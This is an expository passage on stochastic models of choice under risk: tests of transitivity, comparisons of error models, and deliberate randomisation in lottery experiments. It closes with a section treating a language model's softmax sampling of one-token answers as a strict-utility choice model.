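Every Fechner model implies the strong condition, and therefore all three. So does a tremble model with one error rate, because the person then chooses her preferred option with the same probability in every pair. If each pair has its own error rate below one half, her majority choices still follow her preferences, so the weak condition holds, but the strong condition and the triangle inequality can fail. Suppose she prefers a to b and b to c, and errs 10 per cent of the time on those two pairs but 30 per cent of the time on a and c. Her choice probabilities are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. This breaks the strong condition because 0.7 is less than 0.9, and it breaks the triangle inequality because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is greater than 1.

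Random preference in general implies only the triangle inequality. Conversely, with up to five options, if every set of three satisfies the inequality, some distribution over transitive orders produces the choice probabilities. Larger sets need further conditions. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010), the full list has 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

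Restricting which preference orders a person can have leads to stronger predictions. If only her risk aversion r varies, and each pair of lotteries has a single threshold above which she prefers the safer one, then her majority choice in every pair matches what she prefers at her median r. Her majority choices are therefore transitive, but strong stochastic transitivity can still fail. If she takes the safest of three lotteries over the middle one 90 per cent of the time, and the middle one over the riskiest 60 per cent of the time, she takes the safest over the riskiest somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, whereas a Fechner model requires at least 90 per cent.

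The table shows how the verdict depends on the specification. "Separate trembles" means one fixed preference order with a different error rate for each pair.

| p(a,b), p(b,c), p(a,c) | Weak | Strong | Triangle | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 | holds | holds | holds (0.6) | Fechner, random preference, separate trembles |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 | holds | fails | holds (0.8) | random preference, separate trembles |
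| 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 | holds | fails | fails (1.1) | separate trembles |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | fails | fails | holds (1.0) | random preference |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.20 | fails | fails | fails (1.4) | none of them |

### A cycle of majorities from coherent preferences

The two-thirds cycle in the table comes from a paradox about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Three voters rank three candidates as follows:

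- a, then b, then c
- b, then c, then a
- c, then a, then b

Two of the three orders rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a. If a single person draws one of these orders at random for each choice, she will choose a over b two-thirds of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a. Her majority choices form a cycle, although every order she draws is transitive.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. After 30 offers of each pair, he notices the two-thirds cycle and begins to doubt her rationality. She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and that she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her preferences are transitive on any given day because they follow distance from a single building, even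 though her majority choices across the week form a cycle.

If choices come from a mixture of transitive orders, the majorities in a three-option cycle can't all exceed two-thirds. A transitive order can agree with at most two of the three steps (a over b, b over c, c over a), so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Three 80 per cent majorities add up to 2.4, so no mixture of transitive orders can produce that cycle. The limit is higher for longer cycles. With five options, an order can agree with four of the five steps, so all five majorities can be as large as 80 per cent.

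In the same story, another adviser chooses a over b and b over c 90 per cent of the time, and a over c 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but if his choices came from a mixture of transitive orders, he would choose a over c at least 80 per cent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that he is the only adviser whose rationality is in doubt. That conclusion holds if people never make mistakes, but if they do, he may just find a and c harder to compare.

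### Tversky's experiment

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used the weak condition and argued that inconsistency alone could not explain violations of it. He expected some people to follow a rule of ignoring small differences in the chance of winning but not large ones. To find them, he gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary session with his five lotteries. He kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize between neighbouring lotteries but the better chance of winning between the two extremes.

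These eight students came back for five weekly sessions. They chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs of lotteries, with other lotteries mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. The cards showed the chance of winning as a black sector on a disc, without a number. Six of the eight broke the weak condition, all in the direction Tversky expected, and his statistical test rejected the condition for five of them. One student afterwards described almost exactly the expected rule, but when Tversky asked him whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he didn't think so.

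Tversky also gave 36 other students three repetitions of the key pairs. With the original lotteries, 13 met the criterion he had used to select the eight. When he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, only six did. This supports his explanation, since people should be less willing to ignore a larger difference.

### Two reanalyses

Majority cycles can easily arise by chance. Five options make ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible sets of majority choices, and only 120 of them are transitive. Ignoring ties, someone who tossed a coin on every trial would show a cycle about 88 per cent of the time. Unlike Tversky's students, she would not favour one direction. A researcher therefore has to check whether the majorities are large enough to rule out chance.

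Tversky tested his observed violations of weak stochastic transitivity with an ordinary chi-square test. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) showed in *Statistical issues in measurement* that this test was wrong for the purpose. Weak stochastic transitivity only requires certain choice probabilities to be above or below one half. When the data violate it, the closest permitted values lie on the boundary, at exactly one half, where the test statistic does not follow the usual distribution. With a suitable distribution, only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

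Regenwetter and colleagues then replaced the weak condition with the triangle inequality. They used a random preference model with transitivity as the core theory, so a person may draw any transitive order. Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one triangle inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them and borderline for another.

The first student's figures show how flexible this model is. The lotteries run from a, which has the largest prize, to e, which has the best chance of winning.

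| Step in the cycle | How often the student chose this way |
|---|---|
| a over b | 75% |
| b over c | 85% |
| c over d | 80% |
| d over e | 85% |
| e over a | 85% |

The student followed the cycle in 82 of 100 choices, and a suitable mixture of transitive orders would produce 80 on average, even though the choices look like strong cyclic preferences. Over all ten pairs, the student's choices violated six triangle inequalities, each by a small amount. If the mixture model were true, chance would produce deviations this large about a third of the time.

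The mixture that produces 80 is strange, however. It gives equal weight to five orders that each follow the cycle round from a different starting point, such as c, d, e, a, b. Someone with this order prefers the longest shot to the next longest, but prefers all three safer lotteries to either. With the usual utility function and any r below 1, nobody would rank Tversky's lotteries this way, and a person whose r varied within that range could not produce a majority cycle. The student's choices are therefore compatible with transitivity, but not with every theory of taste that implies it.

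A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion over the alternatives it tested. Regenwetter and colleagues object that these alternatives did not include mixtures of transitive orders.

### A new experiment without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 undergraduates whom they had not preselected. They used three sets of five lotteries: Tversky's own with the prizes raised to 2007 dollars, one whose lotteries all had the same average payoff, and one with gift certificates as prizes. Each student again chose 20 times from every pair, with distracting choices in between, and played one choice for real at the end.

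This gave 54 sets of data, one for each student and set of lotteries. The choice proportions satisfied every triangle inequality in 36 of them and violated the inequalities significantly in only two. A test at the 5 per cent level should reject two or three true hypotheses out of 54, so Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the two to chance. But both came from the same student and were significant even at the 1 per cent level, so that student may really have been intransitive.

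Only about 5 per cent of all possible combinations of ten choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequalities, compared with 12 per cent for the weak condition. Regenwetter and colleagues also simulated choices from 1,000 random combinations that broke the inequalities, and their test rejected the model for 77 per cent of these combinations. The test may still miss people who are intransitive only on some occasions, because their choice proportions may satisfy the inequalities.

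In this experiment the choice between the two conditions hardly mattered. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* applies the weak condition to the same 54 sets and finds three significant violations. Both conditions were acceptable for 49 of the 54.

Counting cycles would have given a very different impression. We can group a student's first answers to each pair, then the second answers, and so on, into 20 complete sets and count the cycles of three in each. The student who violated the model had 29 cycles with one set of lotteries and 46 with another. In twelve other cases the count was above 29 without a significant violation, and in six of those the proportions satisfied every inequality. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, similarly criticize a brain-imaging study that used a numerical index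 to identify intransitive people. They argue that the index has no basis in a model of choice and reclassify the participants with stochastic tests.

### What choice proportions leave out

Birnbaum agrees that the weak condition can condemn a coherent person, but he thinks the triangle inequality has a similar weakness, because it too uses only choice proportions. Imagine three people who answer each of the three pairs once in every block of trials, for 90 blocks:

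- One draws an order from the voting example at the start of each block and keeps it until the end.
- One draws a new order from the voting example for every single answer.
- One prefers a to b, b to c and c to a in 60 blocks, and has the opposite cyclical preferences in the other 30.

| Person | a over b | b over c | c over a | Blocks that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one order for each block | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0 |
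| Draws an order for each answer | 67% | 67% | 67% | about 30 |
| Always has cyclical preferences | 67% | 67% | 67% | 90 |

All three satisfy the triangle inequality, including the person who never has a transitive preference. We can tell them apart only by looking at which answers occur together.

Regenwetter and colleagues assume that every answer is an independent draw, as it is for the second person in the table. The probability of any pattern of answers is then the product of the separate choice probabilities. The second person follows the cycle at all three steps in 8 of 27 blocks and goes the opposite way at all three in 1 of 27, so her answers form a cycle in a third of the blocks. Under this assumption, the patterns add no information beyond the proportions, so it makes sense to analyse the proportions alone. But many different mixtures of orders then predict exactly the same data,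 so a researcher can't tell which mixture the person has.

In Birnbaum's true-and-error model, true preferences stay fixed within a block, so only the errors are independent. The pattern of answers within a block is therefore informative, as one of his invented examples shows. Over 200 blocks, someone chooses a over b 79.5 per cent of the time, b over c 60 per cent and a over c 40.5 per cent. These choices just satisfy the triangle inequality, at 0.99 against a limit of 1. But 71 of the blocks contain the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, whereas the best prediction would be about 55 if the answers were independent. The true-and-error model fits well if her true preferences are cyclical in 66 per cent of the blocks, but badly if they must always be transitive.

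Regenwetter and colleagues had practical reasons for using proportions. Five options make ten pairs, so a block with one answer per pair can form 1,024 patterns, most of which would never appear in an experiment with 20 blocks. If the answers are independent, ten probabilities, one for each pair, are enough to calculate the probability of every pattern.

### Are repeated answers independent?

Birnbaum tested the assumption of independence with data from his own earlier experiment, in which 327 people chose between versions of Tversky's lotteries, answering each pair twice. On one pair, 71 people changed their answer, compared with about 146 expected if the two answers were independent. Across all ten pairs, independence failed badly and the true-and-error model fit acceptably.

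This result is unsurprising, since people with different tastes tend to repeat their own answers, and it does not show that one person's answers depend on each other. But it counts against a further analysis by Regenwetter and colleagues, who applied the triangle inequality to 107 sets of pooled data, including Birnbaum's, and found only four significant violations.

Birnbaum compared the 20 rounds of answers from each of the 18 students in the new experiment. For 15 of the students, rounds close together in time agreed more than rounds far apart. If the answers were independent and the probabilities constant, this should happen for about half of the students, and it would happen for 15 or more about four times in a thousand. He suggests that a person's attitude to probability may drift during the session, and shows that gradually changing a single parameter can completely reverse a preference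 order that ranks the safest lottery first. Such drift also fits the people who reversed all 20 of their answers between two blocks much better than independent draws do.

Birnbaum also examined one student's answers to the updated version of Tversky's lotteries. Among four of the five lotteries, the student chose the larger prize from neighbouring pairs 80, 85 and 90 per cent of the time, but chose the lottery with the best chance over the one with the largest prize 80 per cent of the time, as Tversky had predicted. The whole cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds, whereas independent draws from transitive orders would produce it in at most 32 per cent of rounds, or about six. At that rate, the probability of 12 or more is 0.008. Birnbaum is cautious about this result because he picked the most striking of the five possible sets of four lotteries. The test that Regenwetter and colleagues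 applied to all five lotteries did not find a significant violation for this student.

Birnbaum followed up in 2012 with two new statistics for testing independence. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi, Regenwetter and colleagues (2013) answered that nobody knew how often these statistics would reject independence when it was true. In their simulations, that rate depended on the person's choice probabilities and even on how the researcher coded the data. They also reported that Birnbaum's results did not replicate within the same participant, and that the disputed data passed an established test of independence. Passing does not establish independence, though, because 20 answers per pair may be too few to reveal a slow drift.

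### Where the dispute stands

The two sides disagree much more about method than about how people choose. Birnbaum calls the evidence against transitivity "underwhelming". In his experiment with 327 people, he estimated that only about 1 per cent were truly intransitive on the three lotteries he analysed. Of the 183 most consistent people, 141 gave answers that fitted the same transitive order. He suspects that a few of Tversky's students really were intransitive, perhaps because two discs with slightly different sectors looked identical to them. But he rejects the idea that they followed Tversky's rule, because people regularly violate its other predictions.

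Other researchers see more intransitivity. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviews six replications of Tversky's task and finds that many individuals violate the weak condition in ways predicted by a model of how people compare prizes and probabilities. As the voting example shows, such violations alone do not prove that anyone held an intransitive preference. But the model explains the direction of the cycles, whereas a mixture that allows every transitive order gives no reason to expect one direction more than the other. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) continues this work by comparing accounts in which people trade prizes off against probabilities with accounts in which they do not.

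In 2018 David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported predictable cycles with a different set of lotteries. Birnbaum reanalysed their data with the true-and-error model, and the results generally supported the original finding, so at least some of the evidence for intransitive preference remains after correcting for random error. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, notes that researchers still dispute whether this model is the right test of transitivity, but accepts it as a coherent alternative to tests based on choice proportions.

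## Which specification fits human choices best

No specification has fitted best in every experiment. In the most direct comparison, random preference with an added tremble fitted better than the alternatives, but only on a narrow set of lotteries. A later study favoured a version of the Fechner model but did not test random preference. Some people also seem to vary their answers on purpose, which none of the three models describes.

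### Three models on the same choices

Loomes and Sugden (1998) tested predictions that separate the tremble, Fechner and random preference models, including some that hold regardless of the core theory. The tremble model generally did poorly. Subjects made a few dominated choices, which counted against the other two models because the Fechner model predicts too many and pure random preference predicts none. Loomes and Sugden also found regularities that contradict all three models when the core theory is expected utility.

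Tests like these show where a model fails, but not how much the failure matters, so Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, fitted complete models to the choices. They treated the participants as two samples of 46 people who each made 90 choices. The models used different combinations of random preference, Fechner noise and trembles, with either expected utility or rank-dependent theory as the core. In rank-dependent theory, how much people distort an outcome's probability depends on how that outcome ranks among the possible outcomes.

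The models were estimated with random effects. This method assumes that people's preferences vary according to some distribution and estimates its centre and spread from everyone's choices together. It therefore allows for differences in taste without a separate estimate for each person.

The best-fitting model was random preference with a tremble, combined with rank-dependent theory. The tremble probability was about 3 per cent, judging by how rarely people chose dominated lotteries. As people gained experience, trembles became rarer and choices moved closer to expected utility. People may have become better at carrying out stable preferences, or they may have settled on a simple rule that happens to agree with expected utility.

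### How the winning model works

All the lotteries a person saw were built from the same three prizes. We can set the utility of the lowest prize at 0, the middle one at 1 and the top one at 1 + v. A small v means the top prize has little more utility than the middle one, so the person avoids risk. In Loomes and colleagues' version of random preference, v varies from one occasion to the next and follows a lognormal distribution, which keeps it positive.

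Suppose the person chooses between the middle prize for sure and a 75 per cent chance of the top prize, with the lowest prize otherwise. Under expected utility, she takes the sure prize when 1 > 0.75(1 + v), that is, when v is below one third. Dividing both winning probabilities by five gives a 20 per cent chance of the middle prize against a 15 per cent chance of the top one, and the threshold is still one third. If half of her draws of v fall below one third, she takes the safer option half the time in both problems.

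Suppose she distorts probabilities, so that 75 per cent counts as 66, 20 as 25 and 15 as 21. A common weighting function with one adjustable number, due to Drazen Prelec, gives these values when that number is 0.7. The threshold for v rises to 0.52 in the original problem and falls to 0.19 in the scaled-down one. If v has a median of one third and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, she takes the safer option 81 per cent of the time in the original problem and 12 per cent in the scaled-down one. This is a large common ratio effect, which the same random draws of v cannot produce under expected utility.

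The lognormal distribution works here because these lotteries share one set of prizes. It does not work for all the lotteries when an experiment uses several overlapping sets, the case Wilcox found so difficult. A researcher therefore could not simply apply the winning model to a wider range of lotteries.

### Changing the noise changes the person

Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, asked how much estimates of risk preference depend on the error model. They gave 100 Greek undergraduates a standard list of ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery paid €2 or €1.60 and the other paid €3.85 or €0.10, and the chance of the higher prize rose from 10 to 100 per cent down the list. Each student also made the same ten choices with all sums multiplied by five, and some did this version first. Dropping 16 students who failed a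 comprehension check left 1,680 choices.

They compared what they call Fechner and Luce errors. Their Luce rule uses exponential weights, so both are Fechner models in the terms used here. F is a normal curve in the first and a logistic curve in the second, and the two curves have nearly the same shape. They fitted each model with and without contextual utility, Wilcox's repair, which divides the utility gap by the range of utilities in the pair.

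These are the estimates with the normal curve, where r measures aversion to risk and γ measures the distortion of probabilities (at γ = 1 there is none):

| Core theory | Plain noise | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | r = 0.68 | r = 0.58 |
| Rank-dependent | r = 0.65, γ = 0.91 | r = −0.04, γ = 3.35 |

The rank-dependent model describes the same students' choices differently depending on how noise is modelled. With plain noise, the students appear to dislike risk and take probabilities almost at face value. With contextual utility, they seem to have nearly linear utility for money but to treat a 50 per cent chance as if it were about 16 per cent.

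Drichoutis and Lusk also fitted mixture models, in which some choices follow expected utility and the rest follow rank-dependent theory. With plain noise, the estimated share of expected utility choices was 14 per cent under the normal curve and 85 per cent under the logistic. They present this as a dramatic shift, but most of it is a change of labels:

| Plain noise | Larger share of choices | Smaller share of choices |
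|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 86%, r = 0.67, rank-dependent with γ = 0.88 | 14%, r = −0.63, expected utility |
| Logistic curve | 85%, r = 0.69, expected utility | 15%, r = −0.56, rank-dependent with γ = 0.41 |

Both models attribute about 85 per cent of choices to risk-averse preferences with little or no distortion of probabilities, and about 15 per cent to risk-seeking ones. A rank-dependent chooser with γ near 1 behaves almost like an expected utility maximiser, so either theory can replace the other with little loss of fit. The effect of contextual utility on the rank-dependent estimates is harder to dismiss.

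### Fitting old choices and predicting new ones

An extra adjustable number can't worsen a model's best fit to the data, because the researcher could always set it to a value that has no effect. But the model also fits chance patterns in the sample that won't recur. Researchers therefore either subtract a penalty for each extra number or test the model on choices not used to fit it. Drichoutis and Lusk did both. For the second, they left out one student at a time, fitted the model to everyone else and calculated how probable it made the missing student's 20 choices. The table gives the total log-likelihoods (closer to zero is better).

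| Noise | Expected utility | Rank-dependent | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −759.0 | −759.4 | −724.7 |
| Logistic | −747.6 | −747.7 | −730.4 |
| Normal, contextual | −733.9 | −714.0 | −705.6 |
| Logistic, contextual | −729.0 | −715.8 | −710.1 |

With plain normal noise, the rank-dependent model fitted the full sample better than expected utility by 0.7 points but predicted the missing students worse by 0.3. These tiny differences suggest that allowing for distorted probabilities adds nothing useful. With contextual utility, the same allowance improved the prediction by 20 points. A researcher's conclusion about whether people distort probabilities would therefore depend on how she modelled the noise.

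The best predictor was the mixture with normal noise and contextual utility, which also had the best penalised fit. It attributes 32 per cent of choices to expected utility and 68 per cent to rank-dependent theory. The differences between models are modest for any single choice. The best model in the table gives the students' actual choices an average probability of about 66 per cent and the worst about 64, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The students left out of the fitting had answered the same questions as everyone else, so the test shows how well the models predict the choices of new people, but not choices between new lotteries.

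### Why a hundred choices are too few

Predicting one person's choices between new lotteries is much harder. Wilcox simulated this task with Hey and Orme's design. The simulation used 100 choices to estimate each person's preferences and noise, then predicted 50 choices that involved a different set of prizes. The simulated people's preferences never changed, and Wilcox knew which model had produced their choices.

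The true choice probabilities could be expected to explain 60 to 70 per cent of the variation between people in how often they took the safer lottery in the new problems. The correct model, with preferences estimated from the original 100 choices, typically explained barely 10 per cent. Each person's share of safe choices among those 100 was a much cruder predictor, but it did better than the model.

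Small errors in the estimates can combine into a large error in the prediction. Suppose the prizes are 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of money, and a person's true utilities for them are 0, 1, 1.6 and 2. She is then indifferent between 2 units for sure and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 3 units and a 40 per cent chance of 1. The researcher has to estimate the utilities of 2 and 3 units using only choices that involve the zero prize.

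| Estimated utility of 2 units | Estimated utility of 3 units | Predicted chance of taking the sure 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (correct) | 2 (correct) | 50% |
| 1.7 | 1.95 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 2.05 | 7% |

The predictions assume logistic noise with a scale of 0.05. Each estimated utility is off by at most 0.1, but the predictions are almost opposite because the choice depends on the small difference between the utilities.

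Too little data harms predictions more when a model has more parameters to estimate, so rank-dependent theory can predict worse than expected utility even when people do distort probabilities. Wilcox found the problem especially severe for the versions of random preference that he could estimate. In the new problems, only the ratio between two varying utility differences matters, so the model doesn't use what the 100 choices reveal about their absolute size. A poor prediction may therefore come from too little data rather than a wrong model. Wilcox warns that researchers may reject adequate models for this reason, or conclude that a person's attitude to risk changes between settings when it is stable.

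Pooling people, as Loomes and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but the researcher then has to assume a shape for the distribution of preferences.

### When noise stands in for a wrong theory

A flexible error term can also make a wrong core theory fit well. Suppose someone distorts probabilities, and as a result chooses a sure 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 on 95 per cent of occasions. When both winning probabilities are divided by four, she chooses the safer option on only 55 per cent of occasions. Expected utility with one logistic noise scale predicts 68 per cent for the scaled-down problem. If the researcher lets the noise be 3.7 times as large in that problem, expected utility fits both figures exactly. She then looks like an expected utility maximiser who chooses less consistently when probabilities are small.

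Comparing fit on these two problems can't expose the mistake, but testing other problems can. If small probabilities confuse her this much, she should also be erratic in other choices between long shots, including those where both theories give her a clear preference. If she isn't, the extra noise was probably capturing the effect of probability weighting. A variable noise scale therefore needs a rule, such as contextual utility, that fixes in advance how the noise changes from one problem to another.

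The best error model can also depend on the rest of the theory. Stott (2006) fitted 256 versions of prospect theory, each combining a function for the value of money, one for the weighting of probabilities and one for the randomness of choice. The functions interacted significantly, so how well one performed depended on the others. The best version used a logistic choice rule and Prelec's weighting function, but because of the interactions, we can't conclude that a logistic rule would also be best with another core theory.

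### People who switch on purpose

All three models treat variation as something that happens to the chooser. She slips, misjudges or feels differently. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested another possibility, that people give different answers because they want to. Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries, such as these (20 tokens were worth $1):

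- an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens
- equal chances of 32, 45, 45 and 56 tokens

In one part of the experiment, the students answered each of ten such questions several times, with other questions in between and no warning of the repetition. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after the experimenters had told them the questions would repeat. The table shows how many students gave different answers to at least one repeated question.

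| Kind of question | Spread out, no warning | Three in a row, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery dominates | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery is clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| Hard to compare | 90% | 70% |
| Any question | 90% | 71% |

Changes of mood or circumstance are unlikely to explain why students switched when a question was repeated in a row, since only moments passed between answers. Someone who had misjudged a lottery would also have had little reason to reassess it so soon. If these explanations were right, students would switch when the repetitions were spread out but never when they came in a row, and only 23 per cent did this. Another 61 per cent switched in both parts but never on a question where one lottery dominated, and 6 per cent never switched.

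Two further results support the idea that students varied their answers deliberately. When the experimenters offered to toss a coin between the two lotteries for a fee of one token, 29 per cent of the students accepted at least once, which an expected utility maximiser would never do. Of the students who gave different answers when a question was repeated in a row, 79 per cent said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. The experiment paid for only one randomly selected round, so spreading answers across repetitions did not build up a portfolio of winnings.

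The pattern is also hard to explain with particular error models. When repeated questions came in a row, 45 per cent of students switched on the pair of lotteries shown above. A tremble model would need an error rate of about 18 per cent for this pair but near zero for the easy questions. A Fechner model can explain different error rates, but only by differences in utility. The lotteries in that pair differ by 5.5 tokens in average payoff, yet nobody switched when choosing between a sure 98 and a sure 103 tokens, a difference of 5. Agranov and Ortoleva found that closeness in expected utility could not explain the contrast between hard and easy questions, even after they allowed for each student's risk aversion.

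Agranov and Ortoleva's case against random preference and misjudgement depends on an assumption about how quickly tastes or noise change, which the mathematical models don't specify. They acknowledge that a fresh random shock for every answer would fit their data. But such a shock is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of random preference, which attributes changes of taste to things like mood and information. Telling people that a question will be asked three times may also encourage them to vary their answers.

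A person may randomise because she is unsure of her own tastes. Suppose she can see her options in two ways. On one view, lottery a is worth $10 to her and lottery b $6, and on the other view the values are reversed. If she judges each option by its lower value, both lotteries are worth $6. If she also dislikes risk on both views, a coin toss between the lotteries is worth between $6 and $8 on either view, so she prefers it to both. Choosing a on some occasions and b on others has much the same effect as the coin toss.

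Under the three error models, switching is compatible with expected utility. But deliberate switching is evidence against the theory, because a person who strictly prefers a mixture of two lotteries to either one violates it. Consistent with this, students who switched were significantly more likely to show Allais-type violations.

Experimenters can also test for deliberate randomising by adding options to a menu. Under random preference, adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. But someone who randomises deliberately and used to choose b over a every time may start to alternate between a and a new lottery c if c hedges well against a, which raises the share of a. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, in *Deliberately Stochastic*, prove that their model of deliberate randomising implies violations of the random-preference rule.

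Later experiments have found a wish to randomise in many settings. Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one lottery question with stakes ten times as high, and half of the participants still varied their answers. In similar short experiments without lotteries, 34 per cent varied their answers when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42 per cent did so when dividing money between people. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomise openly in each row of a list, where one option stayed fixed and the other changed gradually from row to row. Most people randomised in most of the questions, and over very large ranges of values, so near-indifference does not fully explain this behaviour. Their survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports that the desire to randomise is correlated across different kinds of decision and related to ordinary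 switching.

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the original experiment while recording participants' mouse movements. When repetitions were spread out, 84 per cent of participants switched, compared with 65 per cent when repetitions came in a row. But 24 per cent also switched on spread-out questions where one lottery dominated the other, compared with 6 per cent in the original study. Hedging does not explain those switches, so ordinary mistakes probably contribute too.

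A mouse path that bends towards the rejected option is a common sign of conflict. When repetitions of a question came in a row, the paths became much straighter after the first answer, but when the repetitions were spread out, the paths stayed about equally curved. Adamo and Coricelli infer that people who know a question will be repeated plan their answers at the start and then carry out the plan. The paths could also have straightened because people recognised a question they had just answered, but recognition alone would not explain why so many of them then chose the other lottery.

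## How a language model's choice becomes random

Researchers can only guess how a person's stable preference turns into variable answers. But when a language model answers with a single letter, we know the exact rule because it is part of the software that runs the model.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, based on the prompt. The software divides these logits by the sampling temperature T and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula,

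p(i) = e^(u(i)/T) / (the sum of e^(u(j)/T) over all tokens j),

where u(i) is the logit of token i. It then draws one token at random with these probabilities. To produce a longer text, it adds the token to the prompt and repeats the whole process.

Suppose a prompt describes two lotteries, A and B, and asks the model to answer with one letter. The logits are 3.39 for A and 2.00 for B, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 29.7 and 7.4, so the probability of A is 80 per cent. The software can then pick a random number between 0 and 1 and output A if the number is below 0.8. If we send the same prompt again, the logits will be the same, apart from tiny rounding differences, but the software will pick a new random number.

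The temperature is usually between 0 and 2, according to *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024). Because dividing by a temperature of 0 is impossible, in practice the software always takes the most probable token at that setting.

### The same probabilities from noisy utilities

Adding an independent random number, multiplied by T, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total gives exactly these probabilities too. The random numbers must come from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves the equivalence and uses it to treat a model's one-token answers as economic choices.

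The proof takes a few steps. Dividing every total by T doesn't change which is highest, so we can write v(i) for u(i)/T and add the Gumbel numbers to these. Suppose token i's total is t. The chance that token j's total is lower is exp(−e^(v(j)−t)), and since the random numbers are independent, we multiply these chances for all the other tokens. We then multiply by the probability density of i's total at t, which is e^(v(i)−t) × exp(−e^(v(i)−t)). The result is

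e^(v(i)−t) × exp(−S × e^(−t)),

where S is the sum of e^(v(j)) over all tokens, including i. Integrating over every possible t, with the substitution z = e^(−t), gives e^(v(i))/S, which is the softmax formula.

The probabilities of a one-token answer therefore have the exact form of strict utility, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the noise scale. An observer who saw only the answers could not tell whether the computer sampled from these probabilities or added Gumbel noise to each logit and picked the highest total. This equivalence doesn't imply that the computer adds such noise, or that the randomness comes from errors in evaluating the options.

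### Why one prompt is not enough

For a single prompt, this result rules out almost nothing, because the softmax formula can produce any set of positive probabilities if we set u(i) = T ln p(i). If A has a probability of 80 per cent, a tremble model with an error rate of 20 per cent fits just as well, and so does a random preference model in which 80 per cent of the orders rank A above B. A single prompt also cannot reveal an intransitive preference because, as Buchanan and Foster note, the logits within a prompt are numbers, and numbers always form a transitive order.

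Strict utility is a testable hypothesis only if each option must keep the same utility across prompts. Suppose a model chooses a over b with 80 per cent probability in one prompt, and b over c with 80 per cent probability in another. The odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so strict utility requires odds of 16 to 1 for a over c, or a probability of about 94 per cent. But the model computes new logits for a third prompt offering a and c, and nothing in the softmax formula links them to the earlier ones. If the model chooses a there with only 60 per cent probability, softmax still describes each prompt exactly, but no single set of utilities explains all three.

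Logits from different prompts are also hard to compare. Adding 10 to every logit in a prompt changes no probability, so only the gaps between logits matter. Those gaps are comparable across prompts only if a given difference in utility always produces the same gap. Buchanan and Foster have to assume this, much as the Fechner model assumes one noise scale for every pair.

### What temperature does

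When the answer is one token, the odds of A over B are

p(A)/p(B) = e^((u(A)−u(B))/T).

Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root. Odds of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) become 16 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 2 to 1 at a temperature of 2. The table compares these odds with a case in which the original 80 per cent came from a tremble or a random draw of preferences and did not change with temperature.

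| Source of the variation | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on fixed logits | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| Tremble with a 20% error rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Random preference, with 80% of orders favouring A | 80% | 80% | 80% |

For a one-token answer, finding 94 and 67 per cent would only confirm that the software divides the logits by the temperature. It would provide no evidence about the model's preferences. Comparing temperatures is more useful when something else happens between the prompt and the answer.

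The calculation can go wrong even for a one-letter answer, because several tokens may represent the same letter, and the formula holds for each token but not for their sum. A vocabulary often has separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front. Suppose that each of these has a probability of 40 per cent at a temperature of 1, and that a single token for "B" has the remaining 20 per cent. The total for "A" is then 80 per cent. Applying the formula to that total would give 94 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 67 per cent at a temperature of 2, but the correct figures are 89 and 74 per cent.

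### When the model writes its reasoning first

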